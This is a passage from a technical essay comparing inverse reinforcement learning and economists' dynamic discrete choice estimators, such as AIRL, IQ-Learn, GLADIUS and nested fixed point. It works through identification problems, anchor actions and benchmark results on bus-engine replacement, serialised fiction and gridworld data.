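The bias can be large. Suppose half of all replacement machines are worn on arrival, and owners again keep machines 40% of the time in both states. A new machine must then earn 0.90 more per period than a worn one. With the imitator held at the owners' policy, the best-fitting classifier gives a difference of only 0.26. An imitator trained on that reward would replace 53% of machines instead of 60%. The classifier would then adjust to this discrepancy as training continued, but training couldn't settle at the true reward, because moving away from it would always improve the classifier's fit.

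A transition model can solve this problem by supplying the average of h(s') in place of the observed value. Kang credits this fix to Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024) but explains that a second problem remains. Δ can still vary between states if its expected value next period is the same under every action. This condition held in the earlier example of a cautious and a risky service, so AIRL couldn't determine how much better a good machine is than a bad one, even with perfect averages.

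The connectedness condition fails for the worker whose shifts alternate between day and night regardless of their actions, because no shift can lead to both a day shift and a night shift. AIRL could add 1 to the reward for day shifts, subtract 0.9 from the reward for night shifts, adjust h to match, and produce exactly the same score.

The last condition, a perfect equilibrium, is the hardest to check. Training may cycle or stop at a poor solution, as often happens in other uses of adversarial training. Even when the imitator performs well, g may be a poor reward for a new agent. Fu and colleagues found that the classifier tends to stop penalizing the mistakes of earlier imitators, because it is trained only on the current one's behavior. A new agent trained from scratch will make those mistakes again, and the final reward may not discourage them. They reduced the problem by also training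 the classifier on transitions from the previous 20 rounds.

### The disabled ant

The best-known evidence for AIRL is a transfer test from the 2017 paper. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations of the ant running forwards. They then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant had to find a different gait, so copying the old movements was useless. These are average scores over five runs, measured by the true reward:

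| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL with a state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Whole-history version, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Whole-history version, action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, copied without retraining | −58.8 |

With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. With the alternatives, it didn't move forwards. In a second test, the researchers moved a wall in a maze, and the agent reliably reached the goal only with state-only AIRL.

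This result was striking at the time, and it supports the main idea that a reward can still work after a change that makes the old policy useless. It is weaker evidence that AIRL found the true reward. The learned reward produced about 41% of the score that the true reward did, and a reward for forward movement could make an ant crawl even if it were wrong in many other ways.

The state-only restriction lowered AIRL's performance when the environment stayed the same. On the half-cheetah, another simulated robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one. A likely reason is that the true reward in such tasks usually includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action. However, the action-dependent reward is not guaranteed to work in other environments.

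### An exit action for serialised fiction

Most economic decisions have payoffs that depend on the action, because actions have prices. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) adapted AIRL to this case in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, the study of serialised fiction discussed earlier. At each point, a reader can pay for the next episode, wait until it is free, or give up on the story.

Using exit as the anchor action in AIRL means fixing g at zero for exit and h at zero in the final state that follows. At the equilibrium, h(s) then equals −log π(exit|s), and the score for every other action determines its g.

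For example, suppose that at one point in a story 60% of readers pay for the next episode, 30% wait and 10% give up, and that 20% give up at the following point. Let β be 0.9, and suppose that waiting leaves the reader at the same point for another period. The state values are −log 0.1 = 2.30 now and −log 0.2 = 1.61 after the next episode. The payoffs are then

- pay and read: log 0.6 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 1.61 = 0.34
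- wait: log 0.3 + 2.30 − 0.9 × 2.30 = −0.97.

Reading is worth slightly more than its price, and waiting is unpleasant. This calculation doesn't depend on training the classifier against the imitator, because the anchor serves the same purpose here as in the economists' estimators. The adversarial method adds a way to fit g and h with neural networks when the state is very large, as it is here because it includes the content of the episodes.

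Readers also differ, so the model divides them into a few hidden segments, each with its own reward. EconIRL's *AIRL-Het*, an implementation of the method, alternates between two steps:

1. For each reader, compute the probability of belonging to each segment, based on how well that segment's policy explains the reader's whole history.
2. For each segment, run anchored AIRL with every reader's transitions weighted by these probabilities.

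Lee and colleagues applied their model to 15 months of reading and payment records. Two segments, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. The model predicts that free access can increase what the same user buys later, that delays can move readers towards paid episodes, and that prices based on an episode's content can raise revenue without reducing overall use.

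Some of these predictions depend on the anchor more than others. Changing a price by a known amount changes payoffs but not transitions, so the anchor doesn't affect the predicted response, provided we can infer from the data how much readers value a unit of money. A longer delay changes transitions because it changes when the next episode arrives, so the prediction depends on the assumption that giving up has the same value at every point in a story.

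That claim could be false at a cliffhanger. Readers who dislike leaving a story unresolved will rarely quit there, and under the model, this will imply that they expect to enjoy what comes next.

*Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, provides some outside evidence on delays. It studies a natural experiment in which an American fiction platform shortened the wait for free episodes, across 10,000 series and more than a million users. Shorter waits increased total reading. Moderate reductions could raise revenue. Drastic ones could reduce paid reading, though less so for series with strong cliffhangers. These results agree with the model's prediction that delays can push readers towards paying, but they don't test the size of the effect.

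EconIRL's test of its implementation used simulated readers with known rewards, 61 states and two segments. The implementation assigned 89.5% of readers to the right segment. The test also measured regret, the value lost by acting on the estimated reward instead of the true one. In the segment with higher regret, it was 0.007 after removing an action, 0.015 after a change in rewards and 0.119 after a change in transitions. This pattern would be expected if some of the error in the estimated reward is potential shaping, which doesn't affect the policy unless the transitions change. The method doesn't produce standard errors, so a researcher with real data couldn't directly measure the size of such errors.

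### Learning Q without a contest

In 2021, Divyansh Garg and colleagues introduced IQ-Learn, short for inverse soft-Q learning, which gets rid of the classifier. In an adversarial method, one side looks for a reward under which the expert does better than the imitator, and the other side trains the imitator to do well under that reward. With a softmax policy, the second side's answer is already known once we have Q. IQ-Learn therefore searches over Q alone and reads the reward off the soft Bellman equation:

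r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βE[V(s')|s,a],

where V is the log-sum-exp of Q. Any Q satisfies the equation for its own r_Q, so there is nothing to solve. Kang gives the objective to maximise as

E[r_Q(s,a)] − (1 − β)E[V(s₀)] − (λ/4)E[r_Q(s,a)²].

The first and last averages are taken over the expert's visits, s₀ is the starting state, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large rewards.

The state values in the first two terms cancel from one period to the next, as they did for maximum causal entropy IRL, leaving the average of Q(s,a) − V(s). This is the average log-probability of the expert's choices, so without the penalty, IQ-Learn is behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood, with the network's output labelled Q.

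The first two terms therefore can't distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping. Only the penalty separates these rewards, and it is lower for smaller ones. For the machine owners, a very weak penalty leads to almost the same reward as the least-squares method in the previous section, and a worn machine again comes out as more valuable than a new one, this time by 0.26. A stronger penalty also moves the fitted choices away from the observed ones, because shrinking the reward then lowers the penalty by more than it worsens the fit.

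The objective provides even less information about states the expert never visits. Suppose that owners could also send a machine for an overhaul, which would leave it rebuilt, but no owner in the record has done so. Maximizing the likelihood lowers the value of choosing an overhaul, since nobody chose it. But the values in the rebuilt state don't appear in IQ-Learn's objective, so raising all of them by 10 lowers the inferred payoff from an overhaul by 9 without changing the objective.

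In practice, the network extrapolates these values from the states in its training data. An owner who copied the recorded behaviour would never notice if they were wrong, but a manufacturer who wanted to know whether cheaper overhauls would attract customers would be relying on values the data did not constrain.

The penalty squares an average over next states, so when transitions are random, a program that uses the one observed next state instead of the average runs into the double-sampling problem again. GLADIUS avoids both this bias and the preference for small rewards. EconIRL includes IQ-Learn only as a preview, for use as a diagnostic of imitation.

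## What different estimators return from the same data

The econirl documentation compares thirteen estimators on the same simulated bus-engine data, generated from a known reward. Mileage falls into 20 bins, numbered 0 to 19. Each period, keeping an engine costs 0.01 per bin of mileage and replacing it costs 2.0, with β = 0.95 and σ = 1. Each of three replications follows 500 buses for 80 periods. The newest version of the page shows only five of the estimators, with the same numbers as the full version of June 2026.

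The study scores each estimator in two ways. *Policy distance* is the gap between the estimated and true replacement probabilities. *Welfare loss* is the discounted payoff an owner would lose by acting on the estimated reward when the true one applies. The study measures this loss in the original environment, after a change in payoffs, and after a change in transitions.

| Estimator | Running cost | Replacement cost | Policy distance | Loss, no change | Loss, new payoffs | Loss, new transitions |
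|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.010 | 2.000 | | | | |
| Nested fixed point | 0.012 | 2.011 | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Two-step | 0.011 | 2.008 | 0.0078 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Temporal-difference | 0.012 | 2.013 | 0.0090 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Causal-entropy IRL | 0.012 | 2.011 | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| GLADIUS | 0.029 | 2.031 | 0.0095 | 0.0773 | 0.0795 | 0.0631 |
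| AIRL | 0.020 | 2.034 | 0.0528 | 0.0251 | 0.0261 | 0.0140 |
| Path-entropy IRL | −0.006 | 1.685 | 0.0649 | 0.0987 | 0.1075 | 0.0702 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.016 | 1.519 | 0.0420 | 0.4733 | 0.5252 | 0.1696 |
| Neural causal-entropy IRL | −0.082 | 0.568 | 0.0092 | 3.3450 | 3.2419 | 1.6305 |

The table leaves out four more economists' methods, which gave running costs of 0.011 or 0.012 and replacement costs between 2.009 and 2.011.

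The first four estimators return nearly the same values, as expected, because they all fit the same two coefficients in a correct formula. They also overestimate the running cost by a similar amount, probably because of sampling error in the simulated bus data they share and not a fault in any one method.

Policy distance is a lenient test here because mileage has little effect on behaviour. In bin 0, keeping and replacing lead to the same distribution of mileage next period, so the log-odds of keeping equal the replacement cost, and owners replace 12% of engines. Even in the highest bin, they replace no more than 25% in the solved model. A rule that replaced 18% of engines in every bin would always be within 0.07 of the true replacement probability, so distances of 0.04 to 0.065 are poor.

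### A close fit with a large loss

The neural version of causal-entropy IRL has a policy distance of only 0.009, but its welfare loss is 3.3 before anything changes, more than the price of one and a half engines. Potential shaping can't be the whole cause, because it produces no loss until the transitions change.

The fitted coefficients must therefore describe a different policy from the one that scored well. A replacement cost of 0.568 implies that owners replace 36% of engines in bin 0, but the true figure is 12%. That error would put the average distance over the 20 bins above 0.012 even if the other 19 had no error.

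EconIRL's published source code suggests that an arbitrary constant in the learned payoffs distorted the estimates. The network learns a payoff for every state and action, with no anchor unless the user sets one. The program then fits coefficients to these payoffs by least squares, in a regression that the code describes without a constant term. If the network learned the true payoffs plus a constant k, behaviour would be unaffected, but the fitted replacement cost would be 2 − k and the fitted running cost 0.01 − k/13. With k = 1.43 these are 0.57 and −0.10, close to the reported 0.568 and −0.082.

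Most of the gap could therefore come from a harmless constant that the formula cannot represent. That makes the gap partly an identification problem, because no anchor fixes the constant, and partly a function-class problem, because the formula is too narrow. The bus study can't separate the two.

Other results support this diagnosis. On a different simulated problem in EconIRL's *Abstract MDP 4* (2026), the same neural method had a larger policy distance (0.022) but lost only 0.04 in the original environment. That benchmark scored the network's own policy, not a set of fitted coefficients. EconIRL's *Deep MCE-IRL* describes a test that fixed one action's reward at zero. With 2,000 simulated people over 80 periods, the method passed all nine checks, including those on the reward and on welfare after each kind of change. The test also used the network's full table of payoffs, so it doesn't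 show whether the anchor or the wider function class made the difference.

GLADIUS has a milder form of the same problem. EconIRL explains that GLADIUS's policy distance comes from the value network, while its welfare loss comes from a reward fitted to the linear formula. But a constant doesn't explain the bus result, because one large enough to produce a running cost of 0.029 would also raise the replacement cost to 2.25, and GLADIUS estimated 2.031. An error in the level of Q that varies with mileage is more likely. The error could come from unfinished training or from too little information about the anchor, and the published numbers don't show which.

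### The other gaps

A difference in scale can't explain any of these errors, because multiplying the true reward by a positive number can't make the running cost negative or triple one coefficient while leaving the other unchanged.

Path-entropy IRL and IQ-Learn both estimate the wrong sign for the effect of mileage. With a negative running cost, the reward for keeping an engine rises as it ages, so the fitted owner replaces old engines less often than new ones.

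The path formula in path-entropy IRL differs from the formula that generated the data, but the difference looks too small here to explain the method's error, although econirl attributes the error to it. Under both formulas, the log-odds of keeping in bin 0 equal the replacement cost, so the path formula gives no reason to estimate 1.685 instead of 2. Elsewhere, one extra bin of mileage lowers an engine's value by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2, and mileage rises by at most two bins at a time. The path formula overvalues actions with random outcomes, but under these limits that can add only about 0.02 to an action's value. In *Abstract MDP 4*, where transitions were also random, the path and causal versions had nearly equal policy distances of 0.1046 and 0.1049. The software's treatment of discounting or of the end of the record may matter more, or the search may have stopped in the wrong place.

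IQ-Learn's penalty on large rewards is a plausible cause of the bias, because it pulls the replacement cost towards zero. Using the one observed next state instead of an average, or restricting Q, could also bias the estimate. The study doesn't vary the penalty, which would have tested whether it is the cause.

AIRL's reward included a separate replacement coefficient, so it depended on the action, and AIRL does not guarantee a unique reward in that case. Convergence was also not reported for any of its three runs, so identification and optimisation problems are both plausible causes of its result.

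Whether an estimator reports convergence is generally a poor guide to the quality of its estimates. Causal-entropy IRL never reported convergence, though its estimates match those of the nested fixed point algorithm. The neural version always reports convergence because its code sets the convergence flag whenever training ends, even if it has run out of rounds.

Every estimator in the table lost less after the transitions changed than before, the opposite of what shaping would produce. This is probably because the benchmark re-solves only rewards that fit the two-coefficient formula, whose constant replacement cost acts as an anchor. The study is therefore a good test of whether estimators find the right coefficients, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the normalisation is wrong.

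### Wrong formulas and redundant features

*Abstract MDP 4* isolates the effect of function class. It has 24 states, three actions, and 300 agents observed for 50 periods. The true reward includes the product of two features, but the researchers gave the estimators only the features, not the product. The nested fixed point algorithm had a policy distance of 0.105 and a loss of 0.97. Methods with a flexible reward or policy had policy distances of at most about 0.02. GLADIUS came fairly close, at 0.038, but fitting its estimate to the linear formula gave a loss of 1.16, worse than the nested fixed point algorithm's.

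Nested fixed point and linear causal-entropy IRL gave identical scores to four decimal places in this study. If one of them had given less weight to later choices, their scores should have differed at least slightly when the formula was wrong. So econirl's version of causal-entropy IRL probably weights every choice equally.

Another kind of non-identification is harmless in one experiment in EconIRL's *Abstract MDP 2* (2026). The third feature is exactly twice the second, and the true weights are 1.0 on the second and 0.3 on the third. Weights of 1.6 and 0 would give the same reward in every state, so the data identify only the second weight plus twice the third. Across 20 replications, all four estimators had a policy distance of 0.003 and losses below 0.001, including after the transitions changed. The split between the two weights would matter if a policy changed one feature without the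 other.

The same page also shows that SEES, an economists' method that approximates state values with smooth curves instead of solving for each one, can fail when the future matters more. With 300 states, raising β from 0.95 to 0.99 increased its policy distance from 0.004 to 0.021 and its loss from 0.001 to 0.11. At β = 0.99, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficients in only 20% to 40% of ten replications, compared with 90% for the nested fixed point algorithm. The two-step estimator's coefficients were accurate, but it produced usable standard errors in only one of the ten replications.

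### States that the data rarely reach

In EconIRL's *Gridworld navigation* (2026), 500 agents walk from one corner of an 8 by 8 grid towards a goal in the opposite corner, so the data hardly cover the cells away from the usual paths. The true reward combines a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal with small penalties for each step and for distance from the goal.

| Estimator | Policy distance |
|---|---|
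| Nested fixed point | 0.0004 |
| Two-step | 0.008 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.13 |
| GLADIUS | 0.22 |
| Path-entropy IRL | 0.26 |
| Causal-entropy IRL | 0.36 |
| Neural causal-entropy IRL | 0.40 |
| AIRL | 0.62 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.62 |

The nested fixed point algorithm does well in cells that nobody visited because it uses the correct formula for the reward, and the formula's three parameters apply to the whole grid. Behavioural cloning has no data to learn from in those cells.

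EconIRL says that choices can't identify the step and distance weights, because each penalty is the same for every action in a cell and so cancels out of the choice probabilities. That argument covers only the current payoff. Different moves lead to different cells, so a forward-looking agent's choices still depend on the distance penalty. Another EconIRL guide correctly describes the check behind the claim, which uses only current payoffs, as sufficient but not necessary for identification. With the reward as the page defines it, only one combination of the weights is unidentified. Adding 1 to the step weight and 0.95 to the goal weight changes the reward by a potential plus a constant, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The distance weight is identified in principle, although its effect is so small next to a bonus of 10 that the data may provide little information about it.

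Causal-entropy IRL did badly with the same features as the nested fixed point algorithm. EconIRL reports that the causal-entropy search drifted along unidentified directions and that its policy collapsed in one of three replications. But moving along an unidentified direction doesn't change the policy, so the bad policy is a failure of optimisation. The gap between path-entropy and causal-entropy IRL must also come from the fitting, since the two models are the same when moves are deterministic.

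EconIRL's *Abstract MDP 3* spreads 30,000 observations over 3,000 states. The nested fixed point algorithm, again with the correct formula, had a policy distance of 0.003 and a loss of 0.0007. The loss was 0.011 for GLADIUS, 0.20 for neural causal-entropy IRL and 0.71 for behavioural cloning. The two-step estimator had a loss of 0.0008 and took 1.8 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for the faster nested version.

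All these simulations favour methods that start with the right formula. A researcher with real data doesn't know whether the formula is right, and *Abstract MDP 4* shows how much a wrong one can matter.

### Comparisons by other researchers

O'Briant compared the nested fixed point algorithm with two early IRL methods on 5 by 5 grids. The agents took ten steps from a random cell, and each method saw 100, 500 or 1,000 steps in each of 20 trials. In half the experiments, the agents received normal payoff shocks. In the other half they had no shocks, but 30% of the time "wind" replaced the best move with a random one. The simplest grid had a payoff of 1 in the centre, 0.95 in the two cells beside it and −1 elsewhere. These are the average estimates of the 0.95 from 1,000 steps, with standard deviations in brackets:

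| | Nested fixed point | Projection IRL | Linear-programming IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff shocks | 0.94 (0.05) | 0.93 (0.09) | 0.95 (0.22) |
| Wind | −0.87 (0.14) | 0.58 (0.65) | 0.10 (0.31) |

The first two methods failed under wind for different reasons. The nested fixed point algorithm used the wrong behavioural model, which assumed payoff shocks, and more data didn't help. Projection IRL simulated the wind correctly but had an identification problem, because the agent's best moves often stay the same when payoffs change and its random moves carry no information about payoffs.

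O'Briant also found that projection IRL could be up to 27 times faster than the nested algorithm, and recommends it for problems with many parameters. The largest speed-up came from the smallest dataset on the three-parameter grid, where projection took 2 seconds and the nested algorithm took 55. But projection was slower on the five-parameter grid with 1,000 steps, where it took 386 seconds and the nested algorithm took 66. These results count against the recommendation, at least in problems this small.

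Zeng, Hong and Garcia, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Estimation with High-Dimensional State Space and Finite-Time Guarantees*, compared their single-loop algorithm with path-entropy IRL on a grid, using 30 demonstrations. They report that their algorithm recovered the reward with similar accuracy and converged much faster. Their reward maps show that the high-reward cells are in the right places, but not whether a counterfactual would be accurate.

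Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a harsher version of the bus problem with 20 mileage levels. Running an engine costs 1 per level, replacing it costs 5, β is 0.95, and mileage rises by one to four levels a period. They gave two competing methods, including nested fixed point, the correct formula and the exact transition probabilities, but gave GLADIUS neither. Kang and colleagues report that GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing approaches, including in problems with many irrelevant state variables.

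That seems to conflict with econirl's result, where GLADIUS estimated the running cost at nearly three times its true value, but the designs are very different. In Kang and colleagues' model, owners replace about 9% of engines at level 1, 54% at level 3 and 90% at level 5, so their choices carry a lot of information about the running cost. GLADIUS's error of 0.019 per level in econirl's simulation would be only 2% of a running cost of 1. However, fewer than one observation in a thousand in Kang and colleagues' design comes from level 10 or above, so a good average score is weak evidence of accuracy in that half of the mileage range.

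### Checks before interpreting a reward

A researcher can start by re-solving the decision problem with the exact reward they plan to report, under the original transitions, and comparing the predicted choices with the observed ones. This check would have shown that the neural method's coefficients do not reproduce the observed choices. Their standard errors would not have revealed the problem, because they measure how well the linear formula fits the network's payoffs, not how much the estimates would vary between samples.

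Researchers should also report which payoff they use as the anchor and why its assumed value is believable in every state. Trying a second plausible anchor shows which conclusions depend on that choice. If the method has no anchor, its formula or penalty selects one reward from those that fit the data equally well, and researchers should justify that formula or penalty instead.

Researchers should also state the scale of their estimates, including the shock distribution, the value of σ and any later rescaling. O'Briant rescaled every estimate to lie between −1 and 1, so readers can't use the results to predict the effect of a payment.

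Coverage is easy to check by counting the observations of each action in each state. In one EconIRL simulation, the data miss part of the state space, and the software rejects IQ-Learn's result for counterfactual use even though IQ-Learn passes every other test. For states with few observations, the researcher should say whether the estimate comes from data, from a formula or from a network's extrapolation.

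These comparisons provide little evidence about errors in the transition model. The closest evidence comes from O'Briant's wind experiment, in which the nested algorithm treated random gusts as deliberate choices and estimated a payoff with the wrong sign. With real data, it makes sense to re-estimate the reward under other plausible transition probabilities, especially for actions that people rarely take.

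The most demanding check is to predict behaviour after the transitions change and compare the prediction with what people did. The transitions might change, for example, if a bus company moved some buses to hillier routes or bought engines that wear more slowly. If no such data exist, a researcher can simulate the change under several rewards that fit the original choices and measure how much the predictions differ.
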